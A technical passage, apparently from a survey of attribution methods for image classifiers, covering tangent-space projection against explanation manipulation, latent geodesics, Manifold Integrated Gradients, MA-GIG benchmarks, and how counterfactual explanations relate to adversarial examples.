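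The proof extends the classifier from the surface to the rest of the space. The classifier's values on the surface determine its gradient in the d directions along the surface but not in the other D − d directions, so one can choose the gradient components in those other directions to match the target. The term with c in the circle example extends the classifier in this way.

"Fairwashing" means hiding a discriminatory classifier behind an innocent explanation. In an example from Anders and colleagues, a bank's model gives weight 0.9 to an applicant's gender and 0.1 to income. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equals 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score. That term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but income and taxes now dominate the explanation.

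They also did this with image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained each manipulated network to keep the original's outputs while producing heat maps in the shape of the number 42. The manipulation also worked on test images, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent. A single network could distort the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and IG simultaneously.

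Anders and colleagues propose to project explanations onto the tangent space of the data manifold. Two classifiers that agree on the manifold have the same projected gradient there, so the manipulation disappears. Combined with a decoded line, the score of pixel i becomes

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [P∇f]ᵢ · [J(z − z′)]ᵢ dt,

where P is the projection at the current image. The attributions still add up to the difference in score, because the path moves along the tangent space and the discarded part of the gradient is perpendicular to it. A straight line through pixel space would lose this property. Projection therefore works best together with an on-manifold path, though none of the four methods above includes it.

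The hard part is estimating the tangent space. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. The CIFAR-10 photographs were too different from one another for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder and used the directions with the largest singular values of the decoder's Jacobian. That took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. The projected maps looked similar for the original and manipulated networks and were less noisy than the unprojected maps. They were also considerably harder to manipulate when the researchers trained networks specifically to distort them.

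*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) measured a similar effect in a model's output rather than its input. The network's raw output is a vector, and the final prediction depends only on the vector's direction. One region of the input image could affect the direction, and another could affect only the length. For predictions on a sphere, Grad-CAM without projection placed 72 percent of its attribution on the region that could not affect the prediction. After tangent projection, at least 99.96 percent fell on the region that could affect the direction.

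Projection can give a nonzero score to a pixel the classifier does not use. In the circle example at c = 0, the classifier is f = y, so IG and the chain-rule formula both give x a score of 0, but the projected gradient gives it 1/3. On this part of the circle, a bright y always comes with a dark x, so a classifier that uses y and one that calculates √(1 − x²) have the same output for every realistic image, and projection gives both the same pixel scores. This may be acceptable for studying how the output varies among realistic images, but it gives the wrong answer about which pixels the network uses.

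## Shortest and guided paths in latent space (geometry from 2018, attribution from 2024)

The decoded paths described so far all follow a straight line between two latent codes. Straight lines are convenient but have no special meaning in most latent spaces, and two later attribution methods replace them. Manifold Integrated Gradients (2024) follows the path along which the decoded image changes least in total. It relies on geometry that researchers worked out around 2018. Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to determine which latent coordinates change first.

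### What can go wrong on a straight latent line

As the code moves along the line at constant speed, the decoded image changes at the rate ‖J(z(t))(z − z′)‖. This rate can vary widely because the decoder's Jacobian J varies across latent space. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) trained a VAE on handwritten zeros and ones. Along a straight latent line from one digit to the other, the decoded image changed abruptly at the transition.

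An exact path integral does not depend on the speed along the path, so uneven change alone would not alter the attributions. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over a limited number of points. If most of the change falls between a few neighbouring points, the sum is inaccurate where the score is likely to change.

A straight line can also cross parts of the latent space with few training codes, where the decoder has had little training. In a two-dimensional example from *Variational Autoencoders with Riemannian Brownian Motion Priors* (2020), the straight line between two codes passed through a sparse region, while a shortest path of the kind described below stayed where codes were dense.

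Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, points out the more basic problem that the latent coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose we rotate every code around the origin by an angle of sin(π‖z‖) radians, where ‖z‖ is its distance from the origin. The rotated codes still follow a standard Gaussian, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images. The two models are equally good, but their straight lines decode to different images.

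With two latent coordinates, for example, the codes (−1, 0) and (1, 0) do not move, because sin π = 0. At (0.5, 0), on the line between them, the original decoder produces D(0.5, 0), while the new one undoes a rotation of 1 radian and produces D(0.27, −0.42). Two people could therefore explain the same classifier with equally good decoders and get different attributions.

### The pullback metric

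One remedy is to measure latent distances by how much they change the image. If the code changes by a small amount Δz, the image changes by about JΔz, and the squared size of that change is

‖JΔz‖² = ΔzᵀGΔz, where G = JᵀJ.

The matrix G is called the pullback metric. It acts on directions in latent space, while the matrix JJᵀ from the search for counterfactuals acts on directions in pixel space. Both matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which are the squares of the non-zero singular values of J.

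The length of a latent path z(t) under this metric is the total distance that the decoded image travels through pixel space:

Length = ∫₀¹ √(żᵀGż) dt = ∫₀¹ ‖(d/dt) D(z(t))‖ dt,

where ż is the velocity of the code. A geodesic is a path that minimises this length between two given codes. Rotating the codes as in Hauberg's example changes the coordinates of the geodesic but not the images along it, because the length depends only on the images.

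Length is awkward to minimise directly, since it stays the same however the speed varies along a given route. Researchers therefore minimise the energy instead:

Energy = ½ ∫₀¹ żᵀGż dt.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Length² ≤ 2 · Energy, with equality only when the image changes at a constant rate. Minimising the energy therefore gives a short path along which the image changes at a constant rate.

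A decoder with one latent coordinate shows the effect on speed. Let D(s) = (cos(πs²/2), sin(πs²/2)), which covers a quarter of a circle as s goes from 0 to 1. If s increases at a constant rate, the image moves slowly at first and faster later. The path's length is π/2, or 1.57, and its energy is π²/6, or 1.64. The path s = √t has the lowest possible energy for this length, 1.23, because it moves the image at a constant rate.

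With two or more latent coordinates, the route can change too. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, used the saddle-shaped surface c = a² − b² as a test. Suppose the latent coordinates are a and b, and the path runs from (−3, −3) to (3, −3). The straight line keeps b at −3, so c drops from 0 to −9 and climbs back, and the decoded path is about 19.5 units long. A detour through (0, 0) is longer in latent coordinates, at 8.5 units instead of 6, but c stays at 0, so the decoded path is also only 8.5 units long. When Shao and colleagues trained a VAE on points from this surface, its latent coordinates were not exactly a and b, but the geodesic was still about 35 percent shorter than the decoded straight line.

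### Computing a geodesic

In principle a geodesic is the solution of a differential equation, and Arvanitidis and colleagues solved that equation numerically. It contains derivatives of G, and therefore second derivatives of the decoder, as well as the inverse of G. Shao and colleagues avoided these by replacing the curve with a chain of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T, whose energy is

Energy ≈ (T/2) · Σₖ ‖D(zₖ₊₁) − D(zₖ)‖².

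The two end codes stay fixed. The gradient with respect to a code in between is

−T · J(zₖ)ᵀ [D(zₖ₊₁) − 2D(zₖ) + D(zₖ₋₁)],

which leads to a simple algorithm:

1. Place the codes at equal intervals along the straight latent line and decode them.
2. Compare each image with the average of its two neighbours. The bracket above is twice this difference.
3. Multiply the bracket by Jᵀ to turn it into a latent direction, and move the code a small step that way.
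4. Decode the new codes and repeat from step 2 until the gradient is close to zero.

*Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues, 2025) compares such a chain to a row of springs that relaxes until the tension is even. It also cites a proof that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the best chains approach the true shortest path as the number of points grows. Gradient descent may still settle on a path that is shorter than nearby paths but not the shortest overall.

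This method takes a lot of computation because every round decodes the whole chain again and needs a product with Jᵀ for each inner point. Computing J in full would take far more. For a VAE that turns 9,216 latent numbers into 110,592 pixel values, like the one in the next method, J has about a billion entries. *Geodesic Clustering in Deep Generative Models* (2018) notes that the algorithm of Arvanitidis and colleagues needs such full Jacobians, which common deep-learning software is not designed to compute. A single product Jᵀv takes only one backward pass through the decoder. Shao and colleagues considered even this computationally demanding and used the encoder's Jacobian instead.

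Early geodesic methods worked with shallow networks and small images. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) extended the metric to large GANs such as BigGAN and StyleGAN2, and generalized it from pixel distance to any differentiable measure of difference between images.

### Shortest paths can cross holes in the data

A geodesic under G is the shortest route through the decoder's range, but not necessarily the most realistic. Hauberg illustrates this with data that form a ring in the latent space, with an empty middle. Training doesn't constrain the decoder's output there, and a smooth decoder produces something close to a blend of the surrounding images. Straight lines are the shortest routes in pixel space, so cutting across the middle is shorter than going round the ring. When Hauberg tried this with an ordinary neural network as decoder, the geodesics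 were almost straight lines across the middle.

Arvanitidis and colleagues had already proposed a solution for VAEs, whose decoders can return two outputs for each pixel, a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z). A random image is then μ(z) + σ(z) · ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel. Averaging JᵀJ over the noise gives

G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

because the cross terms average to zero and ε² averages to one. The second term adds length wherever the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly. If σ rises steeply at the edge of the data, it acts as a wall that shortest paths avoid crossing.

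This works only if σ is large away from the data. Ordinary networks extrapolate σ unreliably, and in Hauberg's ring experiment a standard VAE again gave nearly straight lines. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore modelled 1/σ² as a sum of bumps centred on clusters of training codes. The sum is close to zero far from every cluster, so σ is large there. With this change, Hauberg's geodesics followed the ring.

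The corrected metric also made latent distances more meaningful. Arvanitidis and colleagues grouped handwritten digits by distance and scored how well the groups matched the true labels, with a maximum of 100 percent. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the score rose from 78 percent with ordinary latent distance to 94 percent with geodesic distance. For 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 65 to 81 percent. Geodesic distance is harder to compute, however. *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data* (2019), which offers a faster solver, reports that curvature increases sharply where a path crosses regions of decoder uncertainty.

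Hartwig and colleagues keep the path near the data without requiring a decoder with a standard deviation. They train a network to remove noise from latent codes, so that it moves any code to a nearby point among the encoded data. They then minimise the energy, requiring that this network leave the codes on the path unchanged.

### How curved are image decoders?

On photographs, geodesics may differ little from straight latent lines. Shao and colleagues trained VAEs with 32 latent coordinates on CelebA faces and on photographs of house numbers. The geodesics were shorter than the decoded lines, but by much less than on the saddle, and the images along the two paths looked similar. The researchers also scored how well each distance grouped images with the same label (higher is better). Geodesic distance scored 0.778 on the faces and 0.9025 on the house numbers, while straight-line distance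 scored 0.764 and 0.9021.

They conclude that these learned surfaces have very little curvature. A surface can bend without being curved in this sense. If a sheet of paper is rolled into a tube, for example, the shortest paths on it are still the straight lines of the flat sheet. However, low curvature alone does not make straight latent lines good paths, because the latent coordinates could be distorted, as in Hauberg's rotation. The direct comparison of lengths and images is better evidence for judging those paths.

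These results do not contradict those of Arvanitidis and colleagues, because Shao and colleagues used the metric without the uncertainty term that steers geodesics around sparse regions.

### Manifold Integrated Gradients

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) introduced geodesics to attribution in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (MIG). MIG computes the geodesic between the codes of the baseline and the image, decodes it, and applies the chain-rule formula for path attribution. Unlike the formula in Latent Integrated Gradients, this one is complete with respect to the decoded endpoints.

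They used Shao and colleagues' algorithm with two changes. They multiplied by the decoder's Jacobian instead of the encoder's because they found it gave more accurate geodesics. They also chose each step size by a search and allowed up to 300 rounds. The metric is the plain G = JᵀJ, so Hauberg's argument about holes applies to it.

Zaher and colleagues trained VAEs on photo data sets covering 37 kinds of pets and 102 kinds of flowers, with an extra loss term to reduce blur. One example compares the paths from a black image to a dog. Along the geodesic, the area around the nose appeared first, then the rest of the dog, and the classifier's score rose gradually. Along IG's straight line, the score rose sharply at first and then hardly changed, which is the saturation problem described earlier.

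#### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Zaher and colleagues evaluated the maps with two measures from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*. Infidelity tests whether an explanation Φ predicts how the score responds when the image changes by a random amount ξ:

Infidelity = average over ξ of (ξ · Φ − [f(x) − f(x − ξ)])².

Zaher and colleagues suggest taking ξ as the difference between the image and a noisy baseline. The formula multiplies Φ by the pixel changes, so Φ has to be an effect per unit of brightness. If f(x) = 3x, x = 2 and the baseline is black, the path attribution is 6, but the Φ that gives zero infidelity is 3. A path attribution therefore has to be divided by the pixel changes before it is used in the formula.

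Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the image moves by at most a small distance r:

Maximum sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖.

Lower values are better on both measures, but a map that never changes would have a perfect sensitivity of zero and explain nothing. Zaher and colleagues therefore stress that low sensitivity is only useful together with low infidelity. Their results were:

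| Method | Pets: maximum sensitivity | Pets: infidelity | Flowers: maximum sensitivity | Flowers: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Blur IG | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Smooth IG | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| MIG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Smooth IG averages the IG maps of several noisy copies of the image. MIG did best throughout the table by a wide margin, but the results do not show how much of this advantage comes from the geodesic. An encoder tends to discard small disturbances, so x and x + δ can have nearly the same code and therefore nearly the same map. This would benefit any method that uses the same encoder. The obvious comparison is with Enhanced IG, which follows a straight latent line, but Zaher and colleagues only showed example maps for the two methods. In one example the maps looked alike, which they attribute to a nearly flat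 stretch of the manifold.

#### Attacks on the explanation

An attacker can also alter an image to change its explanation while leaving the classifier's answer alone. In the attack that Zaher and colleagues used, the altered image x̃ minimises

‖A(x̃) − A(x_target)‖² + c · (f(x̃) − f(x))²,

where A is the attribution map and x_target is an unrelated image whose map the attacker wants to imitate. They aimed the attack at IG and then measured how similar each method's maps were before and after it. The similarity index they used rewards matching brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical maps.

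On the pet photographs, MIG scored between 0.86 and 0.91 across the three classifiers, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for Smooth IG and 0.36 to 0.48 for IG. On the flowers, MIG scored 0.71 to 0.86, Smooth IG 0.52 to 0.63 and IG 0.35 to 0.41. These scores show that disturbances designed to fool IG rarely carry over to MIG, but not how well MIG would resist an attacker who knows about it and computes gradients through the encoder and decoder. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their method.

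#### Design choices that limit the results

In these experiments, Zaher and colleagues passed the photographs through the VAE and trained the classifiers on the reconstructions. Decoded images therefore resemble the classifiers' training data, while the dimmed images on IG's straight line do not. This training largely removes the problem of the reconstruction gap, but it also favours MIG. Explaining an existing classifier this way would require retraining it, which would produce a different classifier.

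The VAEs could not reproduce the plain black or white images used as baselines, so Zaher and colleagues added such images to the training data. This gives black its own latent code, but it adds no images between black and a dog. The path between them therefore crosses a region without training data, where the images depend on how the decoder interpolates. A counterfactual baseline would avoid this problem, but the comparison with IG used the standard plain baselines.

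### Manifold-Aligned Guided IG

A geodesic depends on the decoder but not on the classifier, so it can pass through regions where the classifier's gradients are noisy. Guided IG avoids such regions by first changing the pixels to which the classifier is least sensitive, but its intermediate images are often unrealistic. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called MA-GIG, which applies Guided IG's rule to latent coordinates instead of pixels. (The Spectral IG paper is a separate work whose first author is also named Kim.)

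#### The argument that Guided IG leaves the manifold

The case for the method begins with a proposition about a single step Δx of Guided IG that starts on the data manifold. It uses the manifold's reach τ, which is the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. A small reach means that the manifold bends sharply or comes close to itself. Let Δx⊥ be the part of the step perpendicular to the tangent space. The proposition states that if

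‖Δx‖ ≤ τ/2 and ‖Δx⊥‖ > ‖Δx‖²/τ,

then the step ends off the manifold. The proof relies on a known bound. Any point of the manifold that is less than τ away from x lies within ‖Δx‖²/(2τ) of the tangent space at x. A step with a larger perpendicular part cannot end on the manifold.

A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1. Suppose the current image is (0.71, 0.71) and Guided IG brightens only the first pixel, by 0.1. The part of this step perpendicular to the circle is 0.07, well above the limit of 0.01. The new point is about 1.07 from the centre, so it has left the circle.

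The proposition is weaker than it may sound because it assumes that the perpendicular part is large, which is nearly the conclusion. This assumption is plausible for Guided IG because each step changes only some pixels, whereas realistic changes involve many pixels together, but that is not a proof. Most steps along IG's straight line would meet the same condition. Kim and colleagues also give a formula for how the errors add up over many steps, but it is an upper limit on the distance from the manifold, so it does not show that the path drifts that far.

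#### The perfect autoencoder

For the latent version, Kim and colleagues assume a "perfect autoencoder" that reproduces every image on the manifold exactly, so D(E(x)) = x. They also assume that its range is exactly the data manifold and that the decoder's Jacobian J has full column rank everywhere. Changing one latent coordinate then moves the image along one column of J, which is a tangent direction, and the path stays on the manifold.

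Real autoencoders do not meet these conditions. The VAEs in the experiments come from large image generators and have thousands of latent coordinates. Many combinations decode to something that is not a photograph, so the decoder's range is larger than the manifold. Kim and colleagues treat the assumption as an idealisation and acknowledge that some images on their paths contain visible artefacts.

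#### The algorithm

MA-GIG works as follows:

1. Encode the baseline x′ and the image x as z′ and z, and start at z′.
2. Decode the current code and compute the latent gradient Jᵀ∇f.
3. Select the 5 percent of latent coordinates with the smallest absolute gradients.
4. Move these coordinates a fraction of the way towards their values in z, and leave the others alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps (200 in the experiments), then set the code to z.
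6. Replace the first and last decoded images with the real x′ and x, and add up gradient times pixel change along the resulting sequence.

Step 6 makes the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), except for the error from using a finite number of steps. On ResNet-18, this error was 10 to 33 percent smaller than Guided IG's. Enhanced IG keeps the reconstruction error in separate links, whereas the last step of MA-GIG mixes it with the final change in the code.

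Coordinates to which the classifier is sensitive tend to change last, so most of the attribution builds up near the end of the path. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the probability of the correct class averaged only 0.05 along the path. This was higher than Guided IG's 0.03, but the classifier still did not recognise the object for most of the path.

The selection rule also depends on the choice of latent coordinates, whereas a geodesic does not. Rotating the latent space would give an equally good decoder but different "least sensitive" coordinates, and therefore a different path.

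#### Are the images on the path more realistic?

Kim and colleagues compared the images along the paths of MA-GIG and Guided IG in several ways. The average perceptual distance (LPIPS) between these images and the input was 27 to 29 percent lower for MA-GIG on all three data sets. This is indirect evidence of realism, because being close to the input is neither necessary nor sufficient for an image to be realistic.

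A better test checks whether each image falls near real photographs in the classifier's internal features. This was true of 57 percent of the images for MA-GIG and 40 percent for Guided IG. Another distance, based on a Gaussian fitted to the features of real images, hardly differed between the methods, at 29.8 and 29.9. Together, the results suggest that decoding makes the guided path more realistic. They do not show whether the decoded path is more realistic than a straight latent line or a geodesic, since the tests included neither.

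### The 2026 benchmark

Kim and colleagues compared MA-GIG with seven other methods on pets, flowers and ImageNet, using three classifiers for each. Every path that needed a baseline image started from an all-zero image. The table shows DiffID scores for the most relevant methods, where higher is better. IG2 is a pixel-space method that builds its path from repeated gradient steps. The latent methods used the VAE from MAR, an image generator trained on ImageNet.

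| Data and classifier | IG | Enhanced IG | MIG | Guided IG | IG2 | MA-GIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet-18 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.382 | 0.464 |
| Pets, VGG-16 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Pets, Inception | 0.344 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.427 | 0.431 |
| Flowers, ResNet-18 | 0.177 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| Flowers, VGG-16 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.254 | 0.222 | 0.346 |
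| Flowers, Inception | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.082 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.182 | 0.271 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.304 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.257 | 0.328 |

MA-GIG scored best in eight of the nine settings. Enhanced IG scored below plain IG in all nine and MIG in eight, although many of these differences are small. The ranking of MA-GIG, Guided IG, MIG, IG and Enhanced IG on ResNet-18 stayed the same with 5,000 ImageNet photographs instead of 500.

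In this benchmark, decoding the path did not improve the scores by itself. Guidance alone gave mixed results, with Guided IG scoring higher than IG in six settings, equal in one and lower in two. The combination beat both Guided IG and Enhanced IG in every setting. A realistic path seems to have helped only when the method also avoided noisy gradients. This fits the earlier finding that a path can stay on the manifold and still collect noise from the off-manifold part of the gradient.

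Another test replaced the classifier's weights with random ones to check whether the maps depend on what the classifier has learned. Maps that change more score higher. MA-GIG scored 0.63, Guided IG 0.31 and IG 0.07, while Enhanced IG and MIG were close to zero. This counts against the worry that MA-GIG's maps mostly reflect the decoder.

Kim and colleagues also found that in some of the flower photographs, MA-GIG highlighted watermarks that often appear with particular species. They interpret this as evidence that the classifier had learned to use them. Removing the watermarks and measuring the change in score would be a more direct test.

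### Why the 2024 and 2026 results disagree

MIG did far better than IG in tests by Zaher and colleagues but usually did worse in tests by Kim and colleagues, although both groups used some of the same pet and flower data. At least four differences could explain this.

The most important difference is probably how long the geodesic was optimised. Zaher and colleagues allowed up to 300 rounds, while Kim and colleagues used two. A path that starts as a straight latent line may not move far from it in two rounds. The scores of MIG and Enhanced IG differed by at most 0.005 on the flowers, but by up to 0.034 on ImageNet. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a fully optimised geodesic would do.

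Computing time is an obvious reason to stop early. On the pet photographs, MIG took about 47 seconds per image with only two rounds, compared with 5 seconds for MA-GIG, 2.3 for Enhanced IG and 1 for IG. If every round takes equally long, 300 rounds would take nearly two hours per image.

The classifiers and VAEs also differed. Kim and colleagues explained ordinary networks trained on photographs, which differ slightly from decoded images. Zaher and colleagues trained their VAEs on the same pets or flowers and added black and white images, whereas Kim and colleagues used existing VAEs. A black baseline may be a poor starting point for a VAE that was not trained to reproduce it.

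Finally, the two studies measured different things. DiffID depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, whereas infidelity also depends on the size of the scores, and maximum sensitivity depends on how stable they are. A smooth, stable map can do well on the 2024 measures and still rank the pixels badly. Running both sets of measures on the same classifiers, with fully optimised geodesics, would show which of these differences matter.

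### Better reconstruction did not mean better attribution

One might expect the most accurate decoder to give the best explanations. Kim and colleagues tested this by running MA-GIG with four VAEs on ImageNet and ResNet-18:

| VAE taken from | Reconstruction error | DiffID |
|---|---|---|
| MAR | 0.00337 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.00353 | 0.254 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.00275 | 0.264 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.00247 | 0.233 |

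The VAE from the image generator Kandinsky had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest DiffID. It was still the best of the four on flowers with VGG-16, so it is not always a poor choice for attribution. Kim and colleagues suggest that a VAE should suit the images it is used on, and note that MAR's VAE often matched or beat VAEs trained on far more data.

Reconstruction error measures how well the decoder reproduces real images, which are the ends of the path, but not what it produces in between. Kandinsky's decoder is also a type that rounds latent codes to entries in a fixed list. If the rounding was active in these experiments, the resulting jumps could be another reason for the low score on ImageNet.

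Kim and colleagues also tried spherical interpolation, which takes little compute and follows an arc through latent space instead of a straight line. This can keep the codes at a typical distance from the origin, which was a problem for medXGAN's halfway codes. On pets with ResNet-18, DiffID fell slightly from 0.464 to 0.457, but results improved in some other settings.

On ImageNet insertion, MA-GIG scores below Grad-CAM, I-GOS and iGOS++. I-GOS and iGOS++ find the regions that most affect the classifier's prediction by optimising a mask based on how the score changes when parts of the image are hidden or shown, which is close to what the insertion test measures. Grad-CAM benefits from marking compact regions. Unlike path methods, none of the three divides the difference in score between two images among the pixels, so Kim and colleagues see them as solving a different problem. Someone who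 only wants to know which region matters most may still do better with one of these three methods.

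## Adversarial examples that the decoder can produce, and the choice of distance (from 2018)

Searching through a decoder is meant to avoid adversarial examples, on the assumption that they lie off the data manifold and that a well-trained decoder seldom produces such images. In 2018, two studies found that classifiers also misclassify realistic images that a decoder can produce, and that a latent search can find these images. A realistic image that flips the label may therefore still be a poor explanation.

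### Fooling a classifier from inside the decoder's range

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, attacked classifiers with entirely new images instead of altered ones. They trained a GAN whose generator D(z, y) takes a class y as well as a code z, so one can ask it for a three. To get a three that a classifier labels as an eight, they searched for the code that minimises

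−log f₈(D(z, 3)) − λ₂ · log c₃(D(z, 3)) + λ₁ · (distance penalty).

Here f₈ is the probability that the classifier under attack assigns to "eight", and c₃ is the probability that a second classifier, trained along with the GAN, assigns to "three". The loss is low when the two classifiers disagree. The penalty keeps z close to a random starting code, so that different searches give different images. This is the same as the latent search for a counterfactual, except for the fixed class and the second classifier.

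To judge whether the attack had worked, five crowd workers labelled each image, and the majority vote counted as the true label. Song and colleagues attacked two digit classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. For changes of size 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the guarantees limit an attacker's success to 35.0 percent for one classifier and 5.8 percent for the other. The latent search succeeded for 86.6 and 88.8 percent of images. The guarantees still hold because the new images are not small alterations of existing ones.

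In the remaining cases, the workers saw something illegible or a digit other than the intended one. A different digit is a failure for an attacker but would be a success for someone looking for a counterfactual.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, started from existing images. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered version x̃ of an image with label y, lying on the manifold, such that

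f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′,

where f(x̃) stands for the classifier's label and p for the true probabilities of the classes. The image must fool the classifier while still belonging to its original class.

To keep the true class fixed, they trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class. For example, they encoded an eight and looked for the change in its code that most increased the classifier's error, moving each coordinate by at most 0.3. Since the decoder for eights should produce only eights, a flipped label means the classifier is wrong. A counterfactual search usually uses one decoder for all classes and stops as soon as the label flips, whether or not the image now shows a different digit.

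Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples in all four of their data sets, although these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The on-manifold changes were visible, such as an eight without its tail or a pullover without its collar. They also made a data set with a known manifold from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. In that data set, ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles, and the point on the manifold nearest to each one was nearly always the original image. On the CelebA faces, the quality of the decoders limited the results.

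Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on images that could have appeared in the test set. This limits the matrix factor JJᵀ from the counterfactual search, which shrinks steps off the manifold but does not distinguish steps along it that change the class from those that change something irrelevant to the class.

Such images can still be useful to the classifier's developer. If removing the tail of an eight flips the label, the classifier relies on the tail. But the same image would mislead someone who took it to show what distinguishes an eight from another digit.

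### Is a counterfactual just an adversarial example?

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed finding counterfactuals by optimisation, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They see two differences. The usual attacks use an unsuitable distance measure that favours tiny changes to many variables over larger changes to a few. Adversarial images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. They add that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can describe that space better.

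Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, show how close the two are mathematically. For a linear score f(x) = w · x + b, the smallest change that brings the score to zero is

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

With suitable settings, the DeepFool attack and the counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues both arrive at this change. Attacks and counterfactual methods can also be equivalent when they use a decoder. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the counterfactual method C-CHVAE with the attack NAE. Both look for the smallest change δ in the latent code for which D(E(x) + δ) gets a different label. If they use the same encoder E and decoder D and every feature may change, they solve the same problem. The paper's experiments use tabular data, such as loan applications, but this argument applies equally to images.

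Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both differences that Wachter and colleagues proposed. They answer the argument about distance by citing attacks that change a single pixel. Such a change is visible and could hardly involve fewer variables, yet it explains nothing. They answer the argument about possible worlds by pointing out that adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed.

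Browne and Swift attribute the difference to the meaning of the variables. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people understand income, whereas the redness of one pixel means nothing to them. They suggest describing counterfactuals in terms of meaningful units inside the classifier, such as a neuron that responds to hubcaps, but acknowledge that researchers cannot reliably find such units. A decoder can also provide meaningful variables, since changing its code can alter a hairstyle or a collar. But meaningful variables are not sufficient, as in the pullover example. People understand what a collar is, but removing it should not stop the classifier from recognising a pullover.

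*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses the true label to distinguish the two concepts. It defines an adversarial example as any nearby image that the classifier gets wrong, and a counterfactual as the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, rightly or wrongly, so one image can be both. The concepts are still not identical, because a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals, such as a nine that resembles a given three, but no adversarial examples.

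This definition is clear but hard to apply automatically, because a generated image has no true label until someone looks at it. Song and colleagues therefore needed crowd workers to label the images.

### Can a better distance separate them?

In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) agree with Browne and Swift that staying on the manifold is not enough, but argue that a distance based on human perception can separate meaningful changes from adversarial ones.

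Freiesleben had already argued that many adversarial examples look almost identical to the original, so a distance that matches human perception should rate them as very close. A search for the closest image with a different label will therefore still find them. He suspects the problem is partly that the classifiers have not learned the concepts people use.

A digit with two latent coordinates illustrates both views. Let a be its shape, from −1 for a five to 1 for a six, and let b be its stroke thickness. Suppose the classifier's score is a + 5b, with "six" for any score above zero. A search that starts from a five at a = −1 and b = 0 has to raise the score by 1. If the squared distance is Δa² + wΔb², the shortest change is

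Δa = w/(w + 25), Δb = 5/(w + 25).

With w = 1, the shape changes by 0.04 and the thickness by 0.19, which gives a slightly bolder five that the classifier classifies as a six. With w = 1,000, the shape changes by 0.98 and the thickness hardly at all, which gives a digit about halfway between a five and a six. The second image looks more like a proper counterfactual, but it doesn't show that the classifier is five times as sensitive to thickness as to shape. If w is close to zero because people barely notice thickness, the search changes almost nothing but thickness, as Freiesleben's objection predicts.

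### Riemannian latent search

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, use the choice of distance for a different purpose, which is to keep the search near the training data. They use the VAE metric of Arvanitidis and colleagues, which adds length where the decoder's standard deviation σ changes quickly:

M(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

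Each step of the search then moves the code as follows:

z_new = z − η · r/‖r‖, where r = M(z)⁻¹∇_z ℓ.

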